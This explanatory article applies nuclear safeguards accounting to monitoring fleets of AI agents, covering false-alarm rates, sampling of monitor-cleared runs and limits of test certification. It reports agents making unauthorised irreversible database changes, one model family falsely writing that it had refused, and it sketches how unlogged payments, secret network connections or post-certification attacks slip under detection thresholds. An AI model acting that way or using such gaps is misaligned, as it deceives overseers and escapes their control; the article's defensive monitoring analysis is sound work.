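With α and β both at 5%, the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations of MUF. In the manual's plant, the threshold would be 4.3 kg and the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be 8.5 kg, just above the significant quantity of 8 kg. The table shows the effect of other thresholds.

| False-alarm probability (α) | Threshold | Chance of missing a loss of 8 kg (β) |
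|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 kg | 1% |
| 5% | 4.3 kg | 7% |
| 1% | 6.0 kg | 22% |
| 0.1% | 8.0 kg | 50% |

If inspectors set the threshold at the goal amount, as in the last row, they would miss half of all 8 kg losses, because measurement errors are as likely to lower MUF as to raise it.

An alarm doesn't prove theft. The manual lists other possible causes, such as unmeasured material, mistakes in copying figures and wrong estimates of the measurement errors. According to the manual, it is fairly straightforward to decide whether a loss is too large for measurement error to explain, but much harder to distinguish theft from an innocent loss.

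### Adding up small discrepancies

An operator can keep MUF at zero by overstating the closing stock, as in the earlier example where 100 units were missing. To detect this, inspectors measure a sample of items in each stratum and subtract their measurements from the operator's values. They then multiply the average difference by the number of items in the stratum. The *difference statistic*, D, is the sum of these results, with a plus sign for opening stock and receipts and a minus sign for shipments and closing stock.

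If the inspectors' measurements are unbiased, D estimates how far errors or falsifications in the operator's figures have shifted MUF. MUF − D therefore estimates the total amount missing, including any that the operator has hidden by falsifying the figures.

D is most useful against thefts spread thinly over many items. In the manual's fuel plant, someone could take 1,500 kg of uranium by removing 0.125 kg from each of the 12,000 powder containers. Suppose inspectors measure 100 containers with an instrument whose random error has a standard deviation of 0.4 kg, or 2%. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, a container raises an alarm only if it reads at least 1.2 kg short. The chance of at least one alarm would be only about 30%, compared with 13% if nothing were missing. Averaging the 100 differences reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 0.04 kg, about a third of the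 amount missing from each container. A test of this average with a 5% false-alarm probability would detect the theft 93% of the time.

Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If the inspectors' instrument read 0.5% low, D would indicate that 1,200 kg was missing from these containers even if nothing had been taken.

D is also less reliable when someone falsifies only a few items, because its value depends heavily on whether the sample includes them. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* explains that falsification increases the standard deviations of both D and MUF − D. It can also make their distributions far from normal, so the simple formula may give the wrong probability of detection.

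Item-by-item tests are therefore better at finding large defects, while D is better at finding small ones. The IAEA's sampling plans currently assume only item-by-item tests. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023) examines whether plans that use both would let inspectors take smaller samples and still reach the required detection probability.

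Combining D with MUF can also reduce the error. For the fuel plant, the manual gives a standard deviation of 212 kg for MUF and 293 kg for D, but only 202 kg for MUF − D. MUF and D both include the operator's measurement errors, so subtracting D from MUF cancels much of that error. If nobody falsified anything, a loss of 3.29 × 202, or about 665 kg, would have a 95% chance of being detected. This is less than half the plant's goal amount.

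Every additional test also adds a chance of a false alarm. The manual controls the overall false-alarm probability for a small set of principal tests and uses the others mainly to check assumptions and find the causes of an alarm. An organisation that ran 20 independent tests a week on its agents, each with α at 5%, would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a week when nothing was wrong.

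### A 1% error in a large plant

A measurement error that is harmless in a small plant can hide several bombs' worth of plutonium in a large one. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990, in a paper called *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* As Lyman explains, Miller used a formula that the IAEA had adopted for the smallest loss that accountancy could be expected to detect:

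E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative error of the balance, and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories. Miller applied the formula to a plant the size of Rokkasho in Japan, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With an error of 1% and one inventory a year, E came to 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities.

This implies that about 7,500 kg of plutonium passes through the plant each year, and that MUF has a standard deviation of about 75 kg. With α at 5%, the balance would have a 6% chance of raising an alarm if 8 kg were missing and a 5% chance if nothing were. Detection is much easier at the fuel plant in the manual because its goal of 1,500 kg is about 0.6% of the 240,000 kg of uranium powder it receives, whereas 8 kg is about 0.1% of a year's plutonium at Rokkasho.

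To bring E down to 8 kg, the plant would have to reduce its error to about 0.03% or take an inventory every 12 days. Miller proposed better measurements of the main process and of plutonium in waste, and *near-real-time accountancy*, in which the plant closes its balance much more often. Weekly balances would detect a sudden loss of 8 kg.

Lyman returned to these proposals 15 years later and found little progress. The IAEA's expected error for a reprocessing plant was still 1% in 2001. A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories are impractical, and the plant has to estimate much of the material while it is still in the pipes and tanks. Kuperman and colleagues reached much the same conclusions in 2014. They also criticised the IAEA for adopting a looser goal based on what its measurements could achieve. The agency had apparently stopped using that goal by 1991,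 which some saw as a move towards stricter standards. Lyman thought the agency might also have dropped it to hide an embarrassing weakness.

Experience at real plants supports the critics. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium for roughly nine months before anyone realised. The accountants noticed an anomaly only after eight months, though this was still before any safety instrument revealed the leak. Four years earlier, the operator and European safeguards officials had described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational.

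At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994, apparently because powder was sticking to the equipment. The operator could measure this residue only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 had reduced MUF to less than 10 kg.

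Miller's calculation covers only accountancy, but inspectors also have other evidence. *Safeguarding reprocessing plants*, a paper by IAEA staff, explains that the agency applies its most intensive safeguards to plants that handle separated plutonium, including seals on tanks and cameras over the spent fuel pools. Kuperman and colleagues consider such measures useful but no substitute for better accounting, because cameras and seals cannot cover all of a plant's pipes, valves and tanks. A good camera record may make a theft less likely without reducing the uncertainty in the material balance.

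### What an alarm means when violations are rare

Even a precise test can produce mostly false alarms. α and β describe how often a test raises an alarm when something is or isn't missing, but the chance that something is missing after an alarm also depends on how common losses are.

Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* illustrates the problem using two overlapping normal curves, one for ordinary operation and one for a loss. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the ratio of the curves' heights at the observed MUF gives the odds of a loss. In the manual's 400 kg reprocessing plant, a MUF of 6 kg is about 11 times as likely if 8 kg is missing as if nothing is, so the odds of a loss would be about 11 to 1. Sandia acknowledges that assuming equal odds beforehand is a simplification. If such a loss happened in only one accounting period in 1,000, the same MUF would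 mean only about a 1% chance that 8 kg was missing.

The same thing happened in the earlier example of the invented fleet, where the monitor raised about 80 true alarms and 10,000 false ones. With a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor is 80 times as likely to flag a violation as it is to flag an innocent run, but there are 9,999 innocent runs for each of the 100 violations. Reviewers therefore have to open about 126 flagged runs for each violation they find.

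In general, if N is the number of runs, d the number of violations, q the recall and a the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are true = qd / (qd + a(N − d))

In this example, only 0.8% of alarms are correct. If 10% of the runs were violations, about 90% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A vendor who tests a monitor on a collection in which half the runs are violations can therefore report that nearly all of its alarms are correct, even if nearly all of them are false for a customer whose runs are rarely violations.

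### How many false alarms can reviewers afford?

Suppose a team of about four people can review 1,000 alarms a week. The true and false alarms together must not exceed that number:

qd + a(N − d) ≤ 1,000

With 80 true alarms, the team can accept at most 920 false ones. The false-positive rate can therefore be at most 920/999,900, or about 0.092%, which is about one in every 1,090 benign runs.

This assumes that recall stays at 0.8, but raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the monitor miss more violations. How many more depends on how well its scores separate violations from innocent runs. The table assumes that scores for both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, and that violations score 3.17 standard deviations higher on average than innocent runs. This matches the monitor's recall of 0.8 at a false-positive rate of 1%. Real scores may not follow these curves,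 particularly at the extremes.

| False-positive rate | Recall | False alarms a week | True alarms a week | Share of alarms that are true | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94 | 50,000 | 94 | 0.2% | 8,300 hours |
| 1% | 0.80 | 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 1,700 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.53 | 1,000 | 53 | 5% | 180 hours |
| 0.01% | 0.29 | 100 | 29 | 23% | 22 hours |

With the team's limit of 1,000 alarms, the false-positive rate would be about 0.095% and recall about 0.52, so nearly half the violations would go unflagged.

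In a nuclear balance, a separation of 3.17 standard deviations is almost enough to keep both the false-alarm probability (α) and the missed-detection probability (β) at 5%. That false-alarm rate is tolerable for a plant that closes its balance once a year, because it produces about one false alarm every 20 years. The fleet's monitor makes a million decisions a week, so it needs a much lower rate. It would need a separation of about 4.7 standard deviations to achieve a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 0.95.

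The organisation can make better use of the same monitor by setting a different threshold for each stratum. Payment runs are few and dangerous, so it could accept a false-positive rate of 5% there, which would produce 500 false alarms from 10,000 runs. Rates of 0.4% for code-changing runs and 0.01% for read-only runs would add 360 and 90 false alarms. The total of 950 leaves room for about 50 true alarms. Recall for payment runs would rise from 0.52 to 0.94, and recall for read-only runs would fall to 0.29. Low recall matters less for read-only runs, because 1,000 violations are needed there to reach the goal amount. If the monitor misses each violation independently of the others, it will almost certainly flag some of them.

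### Auditing only some actions

A simple first check can also reduce the cost of monitoring, with some loss of recall. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, October 2026) tested a system that uses simple rules to select suspicious actions. An AI auditor then examines each selected action together with the agent's earlier steps and can block the action before it happens. The study compared this system with having the auditor check every action, using 81 unsafe and 68 safe recorded runs from a public set of simulated workplace tasks.

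| | Every action audited | Selected actions audited |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| False-positive rate | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

Selective auditing used 69% fewer tokens and halved the false-positive rate, but it caught 59 of the unsafe runs instead of 66. Tokens are short pieces of text, and their number largely determines what an AI model costs to run.

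The difference in false positives is less certain than the saving in tokens. It is based on four wrongly flagged safe runs instead of eight, and the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 2 to 14% and 6 to 21%, overlap. On a separate set of runs reserved for validation, the selective system wrongly flagged 24.2% of the safe runs.

The recall figures also depend on how the researchers counted refusals. The auditor's provider has safety filters that sometimes refused to process a log, usually one with harmful content, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm. Fourteen of the selective system's 59 detections came only from refusals. If refusals didn't count as alarms, recall would be at least 55.6% for the selective system and at least 64.2% for full auditing.

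In the study, raising the alarm threshold lowered both recall and the false-positive rate. The system flagged a run if the auditor called one action malicious or three actions suspicious. When the researchers dropped the rule about three suspicious actions, recall under full auditing fell from 81.5% to 61.7%, and the false-positive rate fell from 11.8% to 7.4%. Under selective auditing, recall fell from 72.8% to 63.0%, and the false-positive rate fell from 5.9% to 4.4%.

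Neither version would be usable on the invented fleet without a much higher threshold. In the test, 59 of the selective system's 63 alarms were correct. At the same error rates, the fleet would produce about 59,000 false alarms and 73 true ones a week, so about one alarm in 800 would be correct. For a team that can review 1,000 alarms a week, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.092%, more than 60 times lower than in the test. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,250 safe runs without a false alarm, and the test had only 68 safe runs.

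### Balancing agents' logs against other records

An audit of logs works only if the logs are accurate. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot delete or change recorded events. An organisation that isn't sure of this can draw up the equivalent of a material balance from records the agents don't control.

Payments are the easiest case. Suppose the agents' bank account starts the week with $400,000, receives $1,000,000 from the company and ends the week with $480,000. The agents' logs record payments of $900,000. The money unaccounted for is:

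$400,000 + $1,000,000 − $900,000 − $480,000 = $20,000

If the bank's records show $20,000 more spending than the logs, someone could have spent money without logging it, or there could be an innocent explanation, such as bank fees or a payment that the agent logged on Sunday and the bank booked on Monday. If innocent differences had a standard deviation of $2,000 a week, an alarm threshold with a 5% false alarm rate (α) would be about $3,300, and the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about $6,600. An agent that left $1,000 a week out of its log would usually escape notice.

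Unlike plutonium measurements, bank records are exact, so a program can match payments one by one instead of comparing totals. This would reveal the missing $1,000. It would also catch an unlogged $20,000 payment that someone had hidden by logging a $20,000 payment that never took place, which would leave the balance at zero.

The organisation can also calculate a counterpart of D to find small errors in the logs. Suppose agents sent 100,000 invoices in a week and reviewers compare 400 of them with the price list. Discounts and exchange rates cause random differences with a standard deviation of $2, so a three-standard-deviation rule would not flag any single overcharge below $6. But if the average overcharge in the sample is 30 cents, the estimated total overcharge is $30,000, with a standard error of $10,000. This estimate is well above the alarm threshold of about $16,000.

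Actions on a computer are harder to balance. An operating system can record *system calls*, a program's requests to do things such as open a file or use the network. A reviewer could compare the network connections in this record with those in the agents' logs. But ordinary software makes many connections that an agent never logs, for example when the software retries a failed request.

Suppose the fleet logs 20 million connections a week and harmless retries add another 200,000, with a standard deviation of 20,000. The smallest reliably detectable excess would then be about 66,000 connections. As in the large-plant problem, that is far more than an agent may need, since it could send out a stolen password with just one.

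Drawing up a balance for each agent helps, just as more frequent inventories help a nuclear plant. Each of the 5,000 agents would have about 40 unlogged retries a week. If that number had a standard deviation of seven, an agent that made about 23 secret connections in a week would have a 95% chance of being detected. But with α at 5% for each agent, the organisation would get 250 false alarms a week, and a single secret connection would still go undetected. To catch or block a single connection, a program has to match connections individually or refuse any destination that isn't on an approved list.

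Some accounting practices make the balance worthless. The IAEA manual warns against calculating waste as whatever is left over, because material unaccounted for (MUF) is then always zero. A finance team would make the same mistake if it booked every unexplained payment as "other agent spending", and so would an engineer who filled gaps in the agents' logs from the bank's records.

Even an honest balance reveals only actions that are missing from the logs or recorded incorrectly. If an agent pays a fraudulent supplier $5,000 and logs the payment accurately, the bank's record matches the log and nothing is unaccounted for. The same is true of an agent that unfairly rejects a loan application and records the rejection. Reviewers can find these violations only by examining what the agent did and why.

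## What does a clean sample prove about the whole fleet?

Suppose reviewers choose 3,000 of the fleet's 1,000,000 weekly runs at random, read the logs and find no violations. This result supports the claim that fewer than about 1,000 of the week's runs contained a violation, but not that none did. Even that assumes reviewers recognise every violation they read.

### The rule of three

If a share p of all runs contains violations, the chance that n random runs are all clean is about (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. To find an upper limit, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

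(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which comes from solving the earlier rule of thumb for sample sizes, n ≈ 3N/d, for the number of violations d instead of the number of checks n. "With 95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a random sample of this size would contain at least one violation at least 95% of the time.

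| Clean random runs | Upper limit on the rate | Violations that could remain in 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples. After 20 clean runs it gives 15%, while the exact formula gives 13.9%. If reviewers miss some violations, the limit has to be divided by their recall. With a recall of 0.8, the limit after a clean sample of 3,000 is 1,250 violations instead of 1,000.

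The fleet's stratified plan supports a claim about harm instead. If violations had done 100 points of harm in the week, its 9,858 checks would have had at most a 5% chance of finding nothing. After a clean result, the organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the harm was below 100 points. It can't be confident that the harm was near zero, because the checks would still have had a 22% chance of finding nothing if violations had done 50 points of harm.

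Detecting violations takes far fewer checks than estimating how many there are. If 100 runs in a fleet of a million contain violations, checking 29,514 runs at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. To estimate the number to within ten either way, with the same confidence, reviewers would have to check about 793,000 runs. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers found three violations in 3,000 runs, the best estimate for the fleet would be 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 200 to 2,900.

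### What a passed test leaves open

The same arithmetic applies when an organisation tests an agent before putting it to work. One trial of each task would be enough if an agent that caused damage on a task always did so. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested whether this is true with nine AI models and 20 tasks in a simulated company's database. The models repeated each task between eight and 32 times, for a total of 2,128 runs. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state and looked for irreversible changes that the task didn't authorise.

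No model did damage on every run of any task. In one task, an agent had to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. Llama 3.3 70B made the change without approval in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did so in five of 32. More capable models did damage on fewer tasks. Opus did damage on one of the 20, compared with seven for a small Llama model. A single run of Opus on that one task had an 84% chance of showing no damage. At that rate, a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

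Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development of the test, a single run was clean 80% of the time on average. For models that Khurdi had set aside to confirm the results, the figure was 57.5%, but only five combinations produced damage, fewer than the study's minimum of eight. The exact percentages matter less than the fact that damage appeared in some runs and not others, so an organisation that tries each task once will probably miss much of what its agents sometimes do.

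Even many clean trials leave a surprisingly high upper limit on an agent's violation rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) reports that an agent doing simulated banking tasks committed no security violations in 20 trials without an attack, but the upper limit on its rate was still 16.8%. The limit would be 13.9% if the paper allowed a 5% chance of a misleadingly clean sample instead of 2.5%. Testers can't lower the limit by counting each action as a separate trial, because the actions within a trial depend on one another. An agent that takes 50 actions in each of 20 trials has not passed 1,000 independent tests.

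Singh examines the certificate that an evaluator issues when a system passes a statistical test. The certificate gives an upper limit on how often a system with a high rate of violations would pass. It doesn't give the probability that a system that passed is safe, because that also depends on how many of the tested systems are dangerous. Suppose 1,000 dangerous systems and ten safe ones take a test that all safe systems and 5% of dangerous ones pass. About 60 systems will pass, and about 50 of them will be dangerous.

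Nor does a certificate cover what happens after the test. Singh considers an attacker who can tamper with an agent's inputs but waits until the evaluator has certified it. Up to that moment the agent's behaviour is exactly that of a normal agent, so no test of its behaviour can tell them apart. Let H be the number of uninspected runs after certification, v the violation rate under attack and p the normal rate. If the evaluator certifies normal agents with probability at least 1 − γ, the expected number of extra violations is at least:

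H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

With 200 uninspected runs, a violation rate of 50% under attack and 1% normally, and a 95% chance of certification, the formula gives 93 extra violations. The number of test runs isn't in the formula, so a longer test wouldn't lower this figure unless it also certified fewer normal agents.

In Singh's randomised trials with banking agents, attacks that began after certification added an average of 1.98 violations per four tasks. Singh then tried monitoring that continued after certification and could withdraw the certificate, which cut violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, although the agents also completed fewer tasks. This is a reason for organisations to keep sampling live runs after an agent passes its tests.

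### Can a monitor read every run instead?

An AI monitor can read all 1,000,000 logs every week, so having people read a random sample of 3,000 adds little for catching violations. A monitor with a recall of 0.8 has an 80% chance of catching a single leaked password, while the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it.

But a monitor can read every run and still miss problems. If it can't detect a certain kind of fraud, running it on ten times as many logs won't help. A second monitor may not help much either if it has the same blind spot, as it might if both are built on the same AI model. Similarly, a badly calibrated instrument in a nuclear plant has the same error however many containers it measures.

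To learn what the monitor misses, reviewers have to sample the runs it has cleared. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 80 of 100 violations and about 10,000 innocent runs, which left about 990,000 cleared runs. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of these at random and find no violations. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the cleared runs, or about 990, could still contain violations. The true number is 20, but the reviewers can't know that, and their sample had only a 6% chance of including any of them.

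The result also gives little information about the monitor's recall. If the monitor caught 80 violations and may have missed up to 990, its recall could be as low as 80/1,070, or about 7%. To show that fewer than 20 violations remained, reviewers would have to read about 138,000 cleared logs without finding a violation.

If reviewers found one violation among the 3,000 sampled runs, the best estimate would be 330 missed violations, which would put recall at about 20%. But the 95% interval for the number missed would run from about eight to 1,840, so recall could be anywhere between 4% and 91%. Reviewers should therefore treat the finding as a reason to look for similar runs, not as a measurement of recall. Planted cases measure recall more precisely, though they may not resemble real violations. Using both methods helps because a sample of cleared runs can reveal a kind of violation that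 nobody thought to plant.

Reviewers of cleared runs also need evidence that the monitor didn't have. In Khurdi's study, one family of models sometimes made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused. The damage was visible only in the database, so an AI judge reading the transcript would have counted these runs as safe refusals, and a person might make the same mistake. For at least part of the sample, reviewers should therefore compare the log with the state of the systems the agent could change.

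IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure its false-negative rate, the share of violations its monitoring misses, on open-ended real traffic. OpenAI said this would take more targeted tests and more red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a system. In its account of 29 October 2026, OpenAI listed red-teaming and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with the audits of internal traffic mentioned earlier.

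How much such audits reveal depends on how the auditors choose the runs and how many they read. If they read 100 random runs that the monitors had cleared and found no violations, up to 3% of all cleared runs could still contain them. With 3,000 runs, that limit would fall to 0.1%. An outsider would need to know the sample size and the auditors' recall to interpret a clean audit.

### Correcting a monitor's count

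A monitor that reads every run also produces a count of suspicious runs, and managers may want to use it to estimate how common violations are. The raw count is misleading because it includes false alarms and leaves out violations that the monitor missed. With q for recall, a for the false-positive rate and p for the true share of violations:

flagged share = qp + a(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, a formula from medical screening:

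p = (flagged share − a) / (q − a)

In the example, the monitor flags 10,079 of 1,000,000 runs, or 1.0079%. Its recall is 0.8 and its false-positive rate is 1%. The correction gives a violation rate of (0.010079 − 0.01)/(0.8 − 0.01) = 0.0001, or 100 violations, which is the correct number.

This works only because the false-positive rate is known exactly. When violations are rare, small errors in that rate can ruin the estimate, as the table shows.

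| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated violations when the true number is 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.99% | 227 |
| 1.00% | 100 |
| 1.01% | −27 |

The formula gives a negative number of violations, which is impossible, whenever the assumed false-positive rate is higher than the share of runs that the monitor flagged. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the organisation would need about 3.8 million runs that it knew contained no violations, which is almost four weeks of the fleet's work.

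Errors in recall affect the estimate less here. Using a recall of 0.71 instead of 0.8 would raise the estimate only from 100 to 113. The false-positive rate also matters much less when violations are common. If 10% of runs were violations, assuming a false-positive rate of 0.99% instead of 1% would change the estimate only from 10% to 10.01%.

The correction can also become unstable when the monitor is barely better than guessing. If its recall is 0.2 and its false-positive rate is 0.1, the formula divides by the difference, 0.1, so any error in the flagged share becomes ten times as large in the estimate. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, because a monitor that flags violations and innocent runs equally often provides no information about how many violations there are.

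Social media companies face this problem because they want to know how often users see forbidden content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run daily for more than a year. The system samples the content that users saw that day, and an AI model labels each item according to a written policy. The system then estimates what share of all views went to content that broke the policy. Labelling with the model was about 15 times faster than human review alone and cost less than a tenth as much.

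Even a very low false-positive rate can distort the result. Suppose 0.1% of views go to forbidden content, and the model has a recall of 0.9 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other views. In a million views, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 999. About half of the measured violations would be false, and the measured share would be 0.19%, almost twice the true share. Dobi and colleagues therefore write the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a minimum.

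They usually publish the uncorrected figure and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. When the figure jumps, they first suspect a labelling error, so they relabel the same items and send the ones that affect the estimate most to human experts. They estimate the model's error rates on items from the same random sample, because a convenient set of test cases may be easier or harder than what users see.

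In the invented fleet, the monitor's false-positive rate nearly equals the share of runs it flags. Its raw count is therefore useless without a correction, and the correction is unreliable. For violations this rare, reviewers would do better to check the flagged runs. If they confirm 80 violations among those runs and find none in a sample of 3,000 cleared runs, the total is at least 80 and, with 95% confidence, no more than about 1,070. This range is wide, but reviewers can calculate it without knowing the false-positive rate.

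### Reading the riskiest runs more often

Many of the violations a monitor misses may score just below its alarm threshold, so reviewers can give cleared runs with higher risk scores a higher chance of selection.

Pinterest's system does this by giving each item a weight:

weight = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views and s is a risk score from another model. The exponents ν and γ set how much views and risk affect selection, and ε is a small positive number that gives every item some chance of selection, however low its score. An item's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the total weight. If every run in a fleet counts once, C drops out. Setting γ to zero then gives an ordinary random sample, and raising γ concentrates the reading on the riskiest runs.

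A sample like this contains a higher share of violations than the whole fleet does, so the estimate has to correct for that. It divides each violation by its chance of selection, so a violation from a rarely sampled group represents many more runs than one from a heavily sampled group. The risk score only affects which items the model labels and is never used as a label, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

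Suppose 10,000 of the fleet's 990,000 cleared runs have scores just below the alarm threshold, and reviewers read 1,500 of these and 1,500 of the other 980,000. If 15 of the 20 missed violations are near the threshold, the reviewers have a 91% chance of finding at least one of the 20. With an ordinary random sample of 3,000, the chance would be 6%.

Suppose they find three violations near the threshold and one among the other runs. Each of the three represents 10,000/1,500, or about seven runs, and the fourth represents 980,000/1,500, or about 653. The estimate is therefore about 673 violations. Without the reweighting, it would be 4/3,000 of 990,000, or 1,320. But even the correct estimate depends almost entirely on one low-scoring run, so it could change greatly from one sample to the next.

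This kind of sample also gives a weaker guarantee when it is clean. All the remaining violations could be among the low-scoring runs, of which reviewers read only 1,500, so the upper limit is about 1,960 violations instead of 990. Pinterest tracks this loss with the *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

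Each sampled run's weight is the number of runs it stands for. For the fleet's 3,000 runs, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 1,530. Dobi and colleagues choose their settings to find as many violations as possible while keeping the effective sample size above a minimum. In their simulations, values of γ between 0.5 and 2 worked well, and precision fell sharply above 2.

An organisation can weight its sample by risk if it mainly wants to find examples of what the monitor misses. If it mainly wants to report an upper limit on how many violations remain, an ordinary random sample of the cleared runs is better.

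### When agents share a fault

Agents built on the same AI model can fail together. An update to the model, a misleading web page or an error in shared instructions can cause the same violation in thousands of runs. The 5,000 agents then provide far less evidence than 5,000 independent agents would.

This doesn't invalidate a random sample of past runs. Once the week is over, the number of runs with violations is fixed, and chance only affects which runs the reviewers draw. The rule of three therefore holds whether 1,000 violations have 1,000 separate causes or one.

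Suppose that five of the 5,000 agents are faulty, rather than one as in the earlier example. Reviewers could read all 200 runs from each of 100 random agents, or they could read 20,000 random runs from the whole fleet. The amount of reading is the same, but drawing whole agents can give a very different chance of finding a violation.

| Violations by each faulty agent in a week | Chance of finding one in 100 whole agents | Chance of finding one in 20,000 random runs |
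|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | 10% | 87% |
| 200 | 10% | over 99.9% |

In every row, reading whole agents gives a 10% chance of noticing the fault, because that depends only on whether one of the five faulty agents is among the 100 read. Randomly chosen runs come from about 98% of the agents, so each additional violation is another chance to notice the fault.

Reviewers could also read four random runs from every agent, again 20,000 in total. In the third row, this would give an 88% chance of finding a violation, slightly better than sampling runs at random from the whole fleet, and no agent would go unchecked. When reviewers find a violation, they can read the rest of that agent's runs and check other agents that use the same instructions or tools. Reading all of an agent's runs from the start makes sense mainly for violations that only show up across several runs.

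A clean sample of whole agents is also easy to misinterpret, because the rule of three applies to the number of agents drawn, not the number of runs. The reviewers drew 100 agents, so the rule's upper limit on the share of faulty agents is 3%, or 150 agents. Together these could have committed 30,000 violations. Applying the rule to the sample's 20,000 clean logs would wrongly suggest that fewer than 150 of the fleet's runs contained violations.

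When reviewers read all the runs of the agents they select, their estimate becomes less precise the more alike each agent's runs are. Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is zero if runs by the same agent are no more alike than any others and one if they all have the same result. If reviewers read b runs of each agent, they need about 1 + (b − 1)ρ times as many runs as with random selection to get the same precision. Khurdi measured a correlation of 0.21 for damage when a model repeated the same task. If the runs of each agent in the fleet were equally similar, 20,000 logs from 100 agents would give about the same precision as 460 logs chosen at random. Repeated trials of one task differ from an agent's ordinary work, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

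Shared causes are a bigger problem for predictions. Suppose that in one week out of ten, on average, a bad update makes 5% of all runs violate a rule, and that other weeks have no violations. After a normal week, reviewers who found nothing in 3,000 random runs could correctly report that the rate had been below 0.1%. The next week would still have a 10% chance of 50,000 violations. Reading more of last week's logs wouldn't reveal this risk, because the cause wasn't present. To show with 95% confidence that bad weeks happen less than 10% of the time, the organisation would need 29 clean weeks under unchanged conditions.

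Conditions often change. If the provider replaces the model on Monday, last week's sample describes a model that the fleet no longer uses. The organisation then has to start counting again, and could limit any damage by giving the new model only 10,000 runs at first. If reviewers read 3,000 of those at random and recognised every violation, a clean result would mean, with 95% confidence, that no more than eight of the 10,000 runs contained a violation.

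## How soon do repeated checks find a violation?

A detection probability means little without a time limit. Suppose the invented fleet produces 1,000,000 logs and 100 violations every week, and reviewers read 30 of the logs each week. If they keep going long enough, they will almost certainly open a log that contains a violation. But on average this takes 333 weeks, more than six years, and about 33,000 violations will have happened by then. This is why the IAEA combines its goal amounts with time limits.

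### Waiting for the first catch

Suppose violations happen one after another. As before, reviewers catch each one with probability fq, the sampling rate times the recall. Let m be the average number of violations up to and including the first one they catch. The first violation always counts as one. With probability 1 − fq the reviewers miss it, and the wait starts again:

m = 1 + (1 − fq)m, so m = 1/(fq)

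If reviewers read 3% of logs and recognise 80% of the violations in them, the chance of catching any given violation, fq, is 0.024, and the first one they catch is on average the 42nd to occur. They have about a 50% chance of catching at least one of the first 29 violations, but it takes 124 violations to raise that chance to 95%, because the probability of missing all 124 is 0.976¹²⁴, or just under 0.05.

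Less frequent violations take longer to find, even though the number that occur before a check finds one stays the same. At 100 violations a week, the 42nd comes after about three days. At one a week, it comes after almost ten months, and 95% certainty of finding a violation takes more than two years.

The same reasoning applies to the fleet's stratified plan, which has a 95% chance of detecting 100 points of harm. With a recall of 0.8, the average harm up to the first catch is about 33 points if all the violations are in read-only runs, 34 if they are in code-changing runs and 44 if they are in payment runs. As long as the sampling rates stay the same, these averages are the same whether the harm builds up over a week or a year, so spreading violations out delays the first catch but doesn't increase the harm done before it, on average.

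### False alarms add up

Reviewers can read random logs every week without raising false alarms, provided they confirm each violation they find. With statistical tests on noisy totals, repetition adds false alarms, just as running several tests at once does. With α at 5%, a weekly test has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of producing at least one false alarm in a year.

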